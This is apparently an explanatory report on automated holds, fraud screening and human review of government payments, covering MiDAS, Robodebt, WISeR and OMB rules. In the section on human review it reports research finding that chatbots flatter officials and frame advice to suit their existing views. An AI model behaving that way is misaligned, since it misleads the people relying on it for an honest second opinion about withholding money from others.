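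The accuracy of the death screening is also unclear from the totals. By July, Treasury had returned about 4,900 of 885 million payments. It returned about 8,600 of the remaining 215 million or so, roughly seven times the earlier rate. The screening might have reached programs with more outdated records, or it might have begun flagging more living people. No one can tell which unless Treasury publishes what the agencies found when they reviewed the returned payments.

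### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Unemployment insurance has suffered from both mistakes on a large scale. GAO estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of the benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023, or $100 billion to $135 billion. Michigan made the opposite mistake from October 2013 to August 2015, when its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could find people guilty of fraud and start taking their money without any official taking part.

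MiDAS compared people's benefits with the income that employers reported for them. If the two seemed to conflict, it sent a questionnaire, applied a fixed set of rules, issued a fraud notice and began collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An official could take over most of these steps but didn't have to. Failing to return the questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

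The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two of these people. Teddy Broe said he missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. Grant Bauserman did protest in time. The agency billed him $19,910 in December 2014 and took his tax refund the following June. It withdrew its fraud finding at the end of September, after almost ten months, and then returned his money.

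Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. The investigators may have prevented some mistakes, but the two groups of cases could have differed from the start.

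Many accounts, including an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The explainer also says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That is close to the number of findings made by computer alone, but those findings were counted as cases rather than people, and the state upheld 15% of them.

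The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they didn't qualify for but hadn't intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS was often right that the agency had overpaid someone, but wrong to call it fraud. Records can show an overpayment, but finding fraud also requires a judgment about what the person intended, and in Michigan a fraud finding added heavy penalties to what the person owed.

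The agency stopped issuing findings made by computer alone in August 2015. When it finished its review two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. People who had lost money filed a class action in 2015, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle it (State of Michigan, 2022). The settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, covered only about 3,000 people, partly because the state's supreme court had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before March 9, 2015.

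### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Arkansas

Many of Michigan's mistakes came from averaging a worker's quarterly wages over every week of the quarter. In one batch of 6,872 reversals, 72% involved this averaging, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the method "income-spreading". Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the carpenter appears to have kept working and hidden the income.

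Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used the same shortcut over a whole year. Its computers spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with the income the person had reported as a debt, unless the person could produce old payslips. The calculation was simple division, though people often call it AI. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and promised refunds in May 2020. A royal commission later reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law.

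In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications by their risk of error. The model didn't stop anyone's money by itself; officials examined the applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. Officials made parents repay whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes or for none. The government resigned in January 2021, after a damning parliamentary inquiry. Early estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents, and the compensation scheme has since recognized more than 40,000. Some parents who lost their benefits in 2014 were still waiting for full compensation a decade later.

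In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. Nurses still interviewed people, but a software formula sorted them into groups with a fixed number of hours, and the nurses couldn't change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The Verge reported in 2018 that a coding error involving cerebral palsy had also given hundreds of people the wrong hours. A judge struck down the rule in May 2018 because the state hadn't given proper notice of it. The state replaced the formula at the start of 2019, but it couldn't go back and provide the care people had already missed.

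These systems mostly used simple rules, and the Dutch model is now old. A leading AI model in late 2026 could read the carpenter's payslips and detect that the wages stopped after five weeks. That would prevent some false accusations, but it would not have stopped Australian officials from choosing to average incomes or Dutch officials from demanding everything back. A wrongful stop is easy to undo only if someone with the power to undo it accepts that it was wrong. In all four places people complained early, but the government kept collecting money or limiting care while it defended the rule, so the slow corrections also had little to do with the software.

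### Delays when people check every payment

Requiring a person to approve every payment avoids automated accusations but delays legitimate payments. One example is Defend the Spend, the payment review that HHS adopted in April 2025 following a presidential order. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the order requires agencies to record a written justification for every payment from the employee who approves it.

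GAO measured the delays at two HHS agencies, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) and the Administration for Community Living (ACL), which funds services for older and disabled people. From January 2025 through June 2026, the median reviewed payment took two days at ACF and three at ACL, compared with one day for payments outside the system. In a separate review of the grants themselves, both agencies used an AI tool to search awards and applications for concepts such as diversity, but HHS leaders made the final decisions.

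Most grantees could probably manage an extra day or two, but the longest delays matter more. In 2025, 7,052 ACF payments (only 3% of the total) took more than a week, up from 578 in 2024. Any one of these delays could make a small charity miss payroll.

To judge whether a review like this is worthwhile, an agency also needs to know how much it saves. The Labor Department's similar process for Education Department programs offers a rough guide. Officials there queried six of 7,600 payments, which averaged about $263,000 each. If all six were entirely improper and the money could never have been recovered, the review saved about $1.6 million, or just over $200 for each payment it covered. If the delay and paperwork cost the recipient and the government more than that per payment, the review did more harm than good.

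The real saving was probably smaller, because a query doesn't prove that a payment is improper. But having to write a justification might discourage some people from making dishonest requests, and a count of queries wouldn't include that benefit.

### How accurate software can be wrong most of the time

Software could spare most recipients these delays by holding only the payments it flags as suspicious. But improper payments are usually rare, so even a low false-positive rate produces many wrongful holds.

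Suppose software screens 1.1 billion payments, as many as Treasury does, and 0.5% of them are improper. It catches 90% of the improper payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. These rates are invented, but that accuracy would be impressive for software that has to read invoices. The software would correctly hold 4.95 million of the 5.5 million improper payments, but it would also hold about 10.9 million legitimate ones, so more than two-thirds of its holds would be wrong.

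If an official needed ten minutes to clear each hold, the 15.9 million holds would take about 2.6 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,300 people. With fewer people, the legitimate payments would wait longer. Treasury avoids this problem because a name in the death records is much stronger evidence than an odd-looking invoice, and because it returns so few payments.

### When a hold is worth the risk

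Being wrong two-thirds of the time doesn't necessarily make the holds a bad idea. If a wrongful hold costs someone $5 and a correct one saves $1,000, an agency should accept many wrongful holds. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is improper, *V* the value saved by stopping an improper payment, and *D* the harm of delaying a legitimate one. A hold has a chance *p* of saving *V* and a chance 1 − *p* of causing *D*, so it does more good than harm on average only if

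*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

which is the same as

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *V*)

Suppose *V* is $1,000. If a delay would cost the recipient $200 in late fees and lost time, the agency should hold the payment only if the chance that it is improper is above 17%. If the delay would cost $3,000 because a family would lose its apartment, the chance has to be above 75%. In the invented example, a flagged payment has a 31% chance of being improper, so the agency should hold it in the first case and pay it in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

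The right choice also depends on how common improper payments are in the program. The table changes only that rate and keeps the software's accuracy and the $1,000 value of *V* the same.

| Share of payments that are improper | Chance that a flagged payment is improper | A hold makes sense if a wrongful delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | $45 |
| 0.5% | 31% | $452 |
| 5% | 83% | $4,737 |

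Software that works well in a program full of fraud therefore may not work well in one with little fraud. Holding payments would have been much easier to justify for pandemic unemployment benefits than for a small grant program with the same few recipients every year.

*V* can be smaller or larger than the payment. An agency that overpays a clinic by $1,000 might recover $800 of it from the clinic's next draw. Stopping the payment then saves only $200, and with a delay cost of $200, the threshold rises from 17% to 50%. *V* is larger if stopping one false claim leads investigators to a hundred others.

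A delay usually does more harm the longer it lasts. A family might manage with a few phone calls if a payment is two days late, but lose its apartment if the payment is a month late. If *D* rises from $200 to $3,000 over that month, a hold that was right on the first day can become wrong without any change in the evidence. This is another reason for holds to expire.

An agency can use the rule only if its estimate of *p* is reliable. If the software rates payments as 30% likely to be improper but only 10% of them are, the agency will hold too many. It can check for this by comparing past ratings with what officials later found. The rule also treats a dollar the government saves as equal to a dollar a family loses. Officials who disagree should say publicly how much weight they would give each.

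The larger danger is that an agency ignores *D*. It can report the money it saves by stopping payments, but recipients' late fees and missed payrolls don't appear in its accounts. If it counts only its own losses, *D* is zero, and under the rule it should hold every payment that has any chance of being improper. An official who calls stopping the safe default also assumes that *D* is zero.

### Whether a freeze can be undone

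Some freezes end quickly. On a Friday in January 2026, HHS told 107 health departments that it had paused more than $5 billion in CDC grants, and it had released the money by Saturday evening, according to HealthDay's *CDC Restores $5 Billion in Public Health Grants After 24-Hour Pause* (2026). The pause probably did the departments little harm beyond the worry it caused.

Other pauses have lasted much longer. From January 2025, presidential orders told agencies to pause infrastructure and climate funding while they checked it against the administration's priorities. GAO later found that more than 2,500 awards, worth $33.6 billion, were still awaiting a decision. According to GAO's *DHS Grants* (September 2026), pauses and terminations at the Department of Homeland Security disrupted some of the work the grants funded.

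Minnesota's Medicaid dispute shows how long even a targeted stop can take to resolve. CMS deferred $243.8 million in February 2026, mainly because of its analysis of spending data rather than evidence of suspected fraud. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* reports that CMS released $131.0 million of this in November, so the state waited about nine months for money that CMS decided to pay. Over a full year, the deferrals Minnesota contests would amount to roughly 18% of the federal money it expected for home care and similar services. A state can use other funds to keep paying providers for a while, but a small provider that isn't getting paid may have no other funds.

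People ordered all of these stops, and the stops ended when people chose to end them or, as with the child-care freeze, when a judge intervened. Software could freeze payments in a second, but the freeze could still last for months if someone has to approve releasing the money.

The hold rule also makes a freeze hard to justify. When software flags a single payment, *p* reflects the evidence about that payment, but for a freeze, *p* is the program's overall rate of improper payments. Even at a high rate of 10%, a freeze would make sense only if delaying a legitimate $1,000 payment did less than about $111 of harm. A one-night delay might stay under that limit, but a month-long delay is unlikely to.

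Delays do more damage when many payments are delayed at once. A clinic waiting for $12,000 of its $60,000 monthly draw can pay its nurses with the rest. If a freeze stops the whole $60,000, the clinic may have to close. Its patients may not be able to go to another clinic, because the freeze has stopped that clinic's money too.

A fraud ring is different because its claims may share a bank account or an address. If that evidence makes each claim 90% likely to be false, holding them is worthwhile even if wrongly delaying a genuine $1,000 claim costs up to $9,000. Other recipients can still get their money.

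## Whether a human reviewer really controls the outcome

Requiring an official's approval protects recipients only if the official notices when the software is wrong and is free to reject its advice. The acting chair of the NEH noticed some of ChatGPT's mistakes but thought he couldn't overrule DOGE. Other officials could refuse but don't, because they trust the software, lack time, or work for someone who benefits when they agree.

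### How people respond to a computer's advice

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who rely too heavily on automated advice follow it when it is wrong and miss problems the software doesn't flag. An official might approve the $9,000 hold on the roof repair without looking for an amended contract, or pay a forged invoice because the software hadn't flagged it. Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore the software instead.

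Experiments on this tendency, known as automation bias, have had mixed results. In three Dutch experiments, participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

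The second experiment did find another bias. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither bias. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

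These results show that people didn't trust an algorithm more than an expert, but people may trust both too much. If selective adherence affects spending decisions, an official who already suspects a small charity might accept a flag against it but question the same flag against a well-known hospital. Requiring the official's prior approval would then add a bias that the software didn't have.

The best evidence for human review comes from staff doing their real jobs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline where workers used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. But they had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. The paper also cites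 earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to other people reduced it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also makes the more serious argument that these policies make faulty tools look safe. An agency can buy a bad system, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official when something goes wrong. The hotline study shows that people sometimes do catch errors, but that doesn't refute Green's argument, because an agency can claim the benefit of human review without giving its staff the conditions the hotline workers had.

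Language models may make over-reliance worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, although its size seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether the user is accountable for the result. Older software might show only a score, but a language model also writes a fluent explanation, which makes its advice more believable, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The paper also notes that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under mental strain.

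A chatbot may also tell officials what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, on subjects such as investing, redistribution and support for public policies. In all 30, the model agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized, and it framed its advice to suit what participants already favored. So an official who tells a chatbot that a clinic looks suspicious, then asks whether to withhold its money, might get encouragement instead of a second opinion. A tool that gives every official the same finding on the same file would avoid this.

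### What an official can check in ten minutes

If each review took ten minutes, the 15.9 million holds in the invented screening example would occupy 1,300 people for a year, assuming they spent every paid hour reviewing payments. Leave, holidays and training reduce a working year to perhaps 1,760 hours, so the agency would need about 1,500 people. Each would review 48 payments in an eight-hour day without a break.

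Medicare's actual workload is even heavier. Jeneen Iwugo, who runs CMS's anti-fraud center, has roughly 500 staff and is responsible for reviewing 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. If all 500 did nothing but ten-minute checks, they would review 24,000 claims a day, or about half of 1%. CMS therefore uses AI to find the riskiest claims. Its analysts still make the final decisions that affect payments, an official at the center said in ExecutiveGov's *Messick*.

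For the most serious cases, CMS set up a "war room" in 2025 where lawyers, investigators and other staff met for three hours twice a week to decide which payments to stop. Iwugo said the war room saved almost $2 billion in less than a year, which works out to more than $6 million per hour of meetings. That figure leaves out any harm to honest providers whose payments stopped. The war room is a good example of software narrowing the number of cases so that people have time to examine those that remain.

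The workload is also small enough for people to review Treasury's matches with death records. At ten minutes each, the roughly 13,500 payments that PYMNTS reported would take about 2,250 hours to review, or a little over one person's working year.

In ten minutes, the official can open the roofer's invoice and the contract and see that the $40,000 billed is more than the $31,000 agreed. The official might also find an amendment, if someone had uploaded it. But ten minutes isn't long enough to call the housing authority, wait for an answer about the rotten beams and confirm that the new agreement is genuine. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* explains that even a match in Do Not Pay, Treasury's database system for checking payments, doesn't prove that someone is ineligible, and the agency has to look into it further.

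A short check can confirm the software's findings but will rarely uncover information the software lacked. A leading model in late 2026 can compare an invoice with a contract by itself, so an official who only repeats the comparison adds little. Officials are most useful when they have time to look beyond the file.

More accurate software makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect. If one flag in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 48 a day will see a wrong one about once a month. A reviewer who approved every flag without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and a supervisor who looked only at the results could hardly tell that reviewer from a careful one.

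### The Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable"

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at a conference on October 21, 2026, that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department short of staff and contract support. He said AI tools would have to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

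Rojas wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges" and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good framework for managing risk, had analyzed its networks, and had a protected zone separating those networks from outside systems. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously. Rojas favored government regulation of AI as well.

These limits would restrict the damage an agent could do. A payment agent might place a two-day hold but be unable to change a recipient's bank details or raise its own limits. But the limits wouldn't show whether a hold was right, because an agent can stay within them and still misread the roofer's contract. Rojas was speaking as an IT and security official and did not say that AI should decide who gets public money.

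Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences". At the event where Iwugo spoke, Sarah Harvey of GAO said that a person needs to review the flags so that CMS considers the full context before it stops a payment.

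Harvey's argument is good if the reviewer can find out the context, but it doesn't refute Rojas's complaint that his department can't pay for the reviewers. An agency in that position has to choose between autonomous decisions, fewer flags and hurried approvals that look like human control. Hurried approvals may be the worst of the three, because they delay the money and use staff time but provide little protection.

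### Medicare's WISeR pilot and the incentive to refuse

Reviewers with time and training may still be a weak check if their employer earns money from refusals. CMS is testing an arrangement like this in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, the six states studied in KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

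WISeR covers 13 medical services in traditional Medicare, the federally run health insurance for older and some disabled people. Doctors and hospitals can ask before treatment whether Medicare will pay. If they don't, their claims are reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests, but a licensed clinician must confirm every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Denials are therefore at level 3 at most.

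The companies can earn a share of the money their denials save Medicare, but the payment method includes nothing for approvals. When a company refuses a request made before treatment, CMS starts with Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. When it refuses a claim for treatment already given, CMS starts with the amount Medicare would have paid. In both cases, CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and speed.

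CMS has tried to discourage wrongful denials. If a denial is overturned on appeal, the company isn't paid for it or may have to return the payment. Doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, and the company pays to process them but can earn only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits the decisions and can end a company's participation.

The adjustment for quality is small, however. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about the program and obtained about 1,000 pages, which show that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. To illustrate with invented figures, a company that would normally earn $500 for refusing a procedure would still earn $450 with the lowest score. If one in five of its wrongful denials were overturned, each would bring in $360 on average, before the cost of reviewing it, while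 an approval would bring in nothing. A 10% penalty can't remove the incentive to refuse procedures on its own, so the threat of an audit or of losing the contract has to do that.

Appeals are also a weaker check than they sound. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor whose request is refused before treatment can appeal only after treating the patient and submitting a claim. A clinic that can't risk going unpaid may cancel the treatment instead, in which case nobody appeals and the company keeps its payment for the denial. DLA Piper also notes that CMS once paid auditors contingency fees, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

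Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the program's first three months, according to the records EFF obtained. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. Companies were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, also reports longer waits, using data from 16 hospitals in Washington State.

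EFF and Cantwell are both strong critics of WISeR, and a high denial rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. CMS designed the program to reduce wasteful care, so it presumably expected many denials. The corrective action plan also suggests that CMS was monitoring the program. The most useful figure would be how often clinicians rejected the AI's advice to deny, but EFF's account of the records doesn't include it. In June Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for figures on approvals, denials, appeals and delays. According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, a GAO determination has opened the way for Congress to repeal the pilot, which may happen before anyone has good evidence.

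About a month before the launch, another of the companies, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every advance request automatically until it was. CMS's rule protects patients by requiring a clinician to confirm denials, but it doesn't require one to confirm approvals, so it provides no check on the spending the software approves.

WISeR's payment rules apply to companies, not to individual clinicians. But a company decides how many cases its clinicians review in a day and whether to keep a clinician who often overrules the software. If HUD paid a contractor a share of every draw it stopped, the contractor's reviewers would be under the same pressure to agree with the software.

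Government staff who earn no commission can still have a milder incentive to approve a doubtful hold if they are judged by how much money they save. Iwugo said CMS gets back about $14 for every dollar it spends fighting fraud. She also said the agency used to avoid anything with legal risk and now weighs that risk against the possible reward. A better measure of staff performance would count legitimate payments released promptly as well as improper ones stopped.

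### Ways to make the review real

Asking officials to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations of the answer are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance. They help only when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone, which is true of the roofing mismatch but not of a judgment about a whole program.

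Having officials decide before they see the software's answer works only if the agency mixes in some payments that the software has passed. If officials received only flagged payments, they would already know the software's answer. An official would read the file, record an amount to pay and only then see the software's answer. If the two differed, a colleague could look at the case. This takes longer, so an agency short of staff might do it for one payment in ten, chosen at random.

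An agency could test whether officials are paying attention by planting errors in the files they review. Airport scanners have long shown security staff fake images of weapons among real bags. The agency could use invented recipients so that nobody's real payment is delayed. If one file in 50 were a planted error, a reviewer would see about one a day. After 100 of them, or about five months, the agency could estimate that reviewer's success rate to within about nine percentage points. There is little direct evidence of how well this works for reviewing public payments, but trying it would produce that evidence and take only about 2% of reviewers' time.

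It is relatively easy to count how often officials overrule the software, but Green warns that the count can mislead. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommended holds, of which 100 are wrong, and each office rejects 100. The counts would match even if one office rejected all the wrong holds and the other rejected none of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holds rejected | 90 | 10 |
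| Correct holds rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong holds left in place | 10 | 90 |
| Rate of overruling | 10% | 10% |

Office A has removed most of the software's mistakes. Office B has done no better than it would have by rejecting holds at random, and has released 90 improper payments. An agency can tell them apart only by having someone else thoroughly investigate a sample of the decisions. A rejection rate close to zero is just as hard to interpret, because the software may be excellent or the officials may not be reading the files. Still, the rate takes little effort to track, and a sudden change in it is a sign that something needs a closer look.

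None of this helps if rejecting a hold is harder than approving it. Hotline workers overruled wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor, but they might have caught more without that step. An agency could require the same short written reason for either decision and let reviewers spend an hour on a difficult case without missing a daily target. The finding that accountability reduces automation bias also supports putting the official's name on the notice, as long as that official can release the money.

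Agencies can also send officials fewer cases and choose those where a person can add something. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) deals with AI adjudicators that assume facts they don't have. A system that detected that the amendment to the roofing contract was missing could request it from the housing authority or pass the file to someone who would.

### Sampling and audits in place of case-by-case approval

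Green proposes making institutions responsible for oversight instead of the official reviewing the decision. An agency would have to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that any human review it relies on works in practice. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the system. The agency could then let the system make routine decisions and have people investigate a sample of them.

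Officials could review a random sample of 1,000 of the 15.9 million holds and spend two hours on each, long enough to call the recipient and ask for missing documents. This would take 2,000 hours instead of 2.6 million. If about 69% of the holds were wrong, as in the invented example, officials could estimate the rate from the sample to within about three percentage points. They would learn that the software was unfit for use, and might learn it sooner than 1,500 hurried reviewers who each saw only their own files.

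But sampling reveals the pattern without helping most of the people affected, because the sample would include only about 690 of the 10.9 million legitimate payments on hold. Everyone else would have to appeal, wait for the hold to expire, or wait for the agency to correct the software and release similar payments.

Random samples are also bad at finding rare problems. In the same example, the software lets through about 550,000 improper payments among more than a billion, or one in 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none. An error that affected only clinics in one small state could also go unnoticed. Auditors would have to sample extra cases from small groups of recipients and from places where complaints had risen. They would also have to use tips and investigations to look for missed fraud.

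An agency can also adjust its checks to a recipient's record. WISeR exempts doctors and other providers from review for a year if at least 80% of their requests have been approved, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). This reduces the review work and rewards good records. But wrongful denials count against a provider's record, so a company that denies too many requests also keeps more providers under review and can earn more from reviewing them. An independent auditor should therefore rate providers' records.

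Continuous checking requires agencies to reorganize. Schmitz and colleagues recommend independent audits and tools that let staff without technical training monitor an agent in terms familiar from their own work. They also warn that many public offices still do part of their work by hand or in old systems, so the agent's log may be incomplete. An auditor who samples only from the log would miss a hold that an employee had placed by phone. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for software flaws rely too much on another program's assurances. Such overreliance would be a risk for any agency that wants one AI system to audit another.

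Reviewing a sample of decisions works for a check that software repeats millions of times, but not for a program freeze. A department might consider two or three freezes in a year, too few to estimate an error rate, and a treatment center could close before an auditor picked its case. With so few decisions, a senior official can spend weeks on each one, calling the states and clinics that would lose money and asking what the software's figures leave out.

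## What current rules on automated decisions require

Rules on automated decisions often give people a right to ask for human review, but few require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Most rules also protect only individuals, so a family that loses its food stamps has much stronger rights than a housing authority that loses a grant, even if the grant pays to house thousands of families.

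### A hearing before benefits stop

In the United States, people on welfare get their strongest protection from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City let recipients object in writing before it cut them off, but gave them a hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated due process, because people with no other income would have nothing to live on while they waited. Before ending benefits, an agency must give recipients notice and reasons, then let them speak to an impartial decision-maker and question the witnesses against them. An agency that used software to end someone's welfare without such a hearing would violate the ruling even if the decision rested on correct facts.

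Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court limited this right. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits after collecting medical reports and letting him reply in writing. The Court held that they didn't have to do more before ending the benefits, partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on being poor. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won.

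Courts now weigh the harm to the recipient, the risk of a mistake and the cost to the government, which are similar to the factors in the formula for payment holds. They also consider how much another safeguard would reduce mistakes. Under that test, a court might decide that a hurried official's approval adds little protection. It might also require a hearing before cuts made by a system whose decisions are reversed as often as those of Michigan's MiDAS were.

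A court can order an agency to restore benefits only if someone sues, and even a successful appeal can come too late. In The Contrarian, Steiger describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. An automated system ended her benefits in 2009 because she had missed an appointment while in the hospital, and she died the day before her appeal succeeded.

### Checking a computer match before acting on it

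Federal agencies began comparing their records by computer in the 1970s. In 1977, for example, Project Match looked for federal employees improperly receiving welfare. Congress later worried that agencies were acting against people based on inaccurate data, and in 1988 it passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act.

*Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) explains that an agency must verify the results of a computer match before it suspends, reduces, ends or denies someone's benefits. It must also give the person a chance to contest the information. A board inside each agency approves the written agreements that govern its matching programs.

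The Act comes closer than most US rules to requiring a check before a payment hold. If a person whom official records list as dead is actually alive, the Act may forbid software from holding their $1,900 benefit payment because of the match alone, unless an exception applies. But the Act calls for investigation and confirmation without saying that a person must do them, so an agency might argue that a second automated lookup is enough.

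A person harmed by a violation can sue under the Privacy Act. An agency that supplies records must stop sharing them if it has reason to believe the receiving agency isn't verifying its matches.

The Act covers only US citizens and permanent residents. According to Ortiz, it has exceptions for law enforcement and for some fraud searches by inspectors general, and GAO found that agencies disagreed about its scope. The U.S. Code definition of a matching program includes people who provide services under a benefit program, such as, potentially, a doctor. That definition doesn't cover the roof repair, because software that compares an invoice with a contract isn't matching records about a person's benefits.

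### OMB's rules for "high-impact" AI

The main federal rules on agencies' use of AI are in M-25-21, a memo that OMB issued on April 3, 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memo and an earlier one from the Biden administration to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

The memo's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, safety, civil rights, or an individual's or entity's access to government programs or critical resources. A tool that decides whether a charity gets a grant could therefore qualify. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to detect fraudulent use of government services, rule on benefits, or allocate care under public health insurance. An agency that thinks its tool is an exception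 must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who didn't help develop the system must check the assessment, and an official must sign it. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators and provide "suitable" human oversight. It must also let the public comment and, when appropriate, offer affected individuals a timely human review and an appeal.

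These rules don't require an official to approve each decision. The memo gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm and can't practically wait for approval. A level 5 system that held payments could therefore comply if the agency tested and monitored it properly. The right to appeal is for "individuals", so a charity's loss of access can make a tool high-impact without giving the charity that right.

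If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must safely stop using it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the requirements where practical.

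The memo doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a system like Australia's Robodebt, even though that system caused harm by applying a simple rule.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the requirements or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, including the Labor Department and the VA, but a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Others no longer had to comply because they had relabeled their systems. The Energy Department, for example, relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, FedScoop reported. One was Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the new label may be right. But the Federation of American Scientists argues that giving agencies this much discretion makes the rules harder to apply consistently.

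### The Small Business Administration's fraud tool

A Small Business Administration (SBA) project shows how much depends on how a system is labeled. In January 2026, the agency signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA (2026) announced in July that it was expanding the work and said the software would find leads, support criminal cases and help recover money.

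The SBA's inspector general thought the tool met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers said it didn't, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to an advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency had also left the pilot out of its public inventory, had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

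OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for detecting fraud is high-impact. The managers' best counterargument is that the tool only provides leads, which investigators then check. That may turn out to be true, but an agency without a process for classifying its tools is poorly placed to rebut the presumption. The pilot exemption is also a weak defense after the pilot has expanded. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. FedScoop's account doesn't mention any penalty or an order to turn the tool off.

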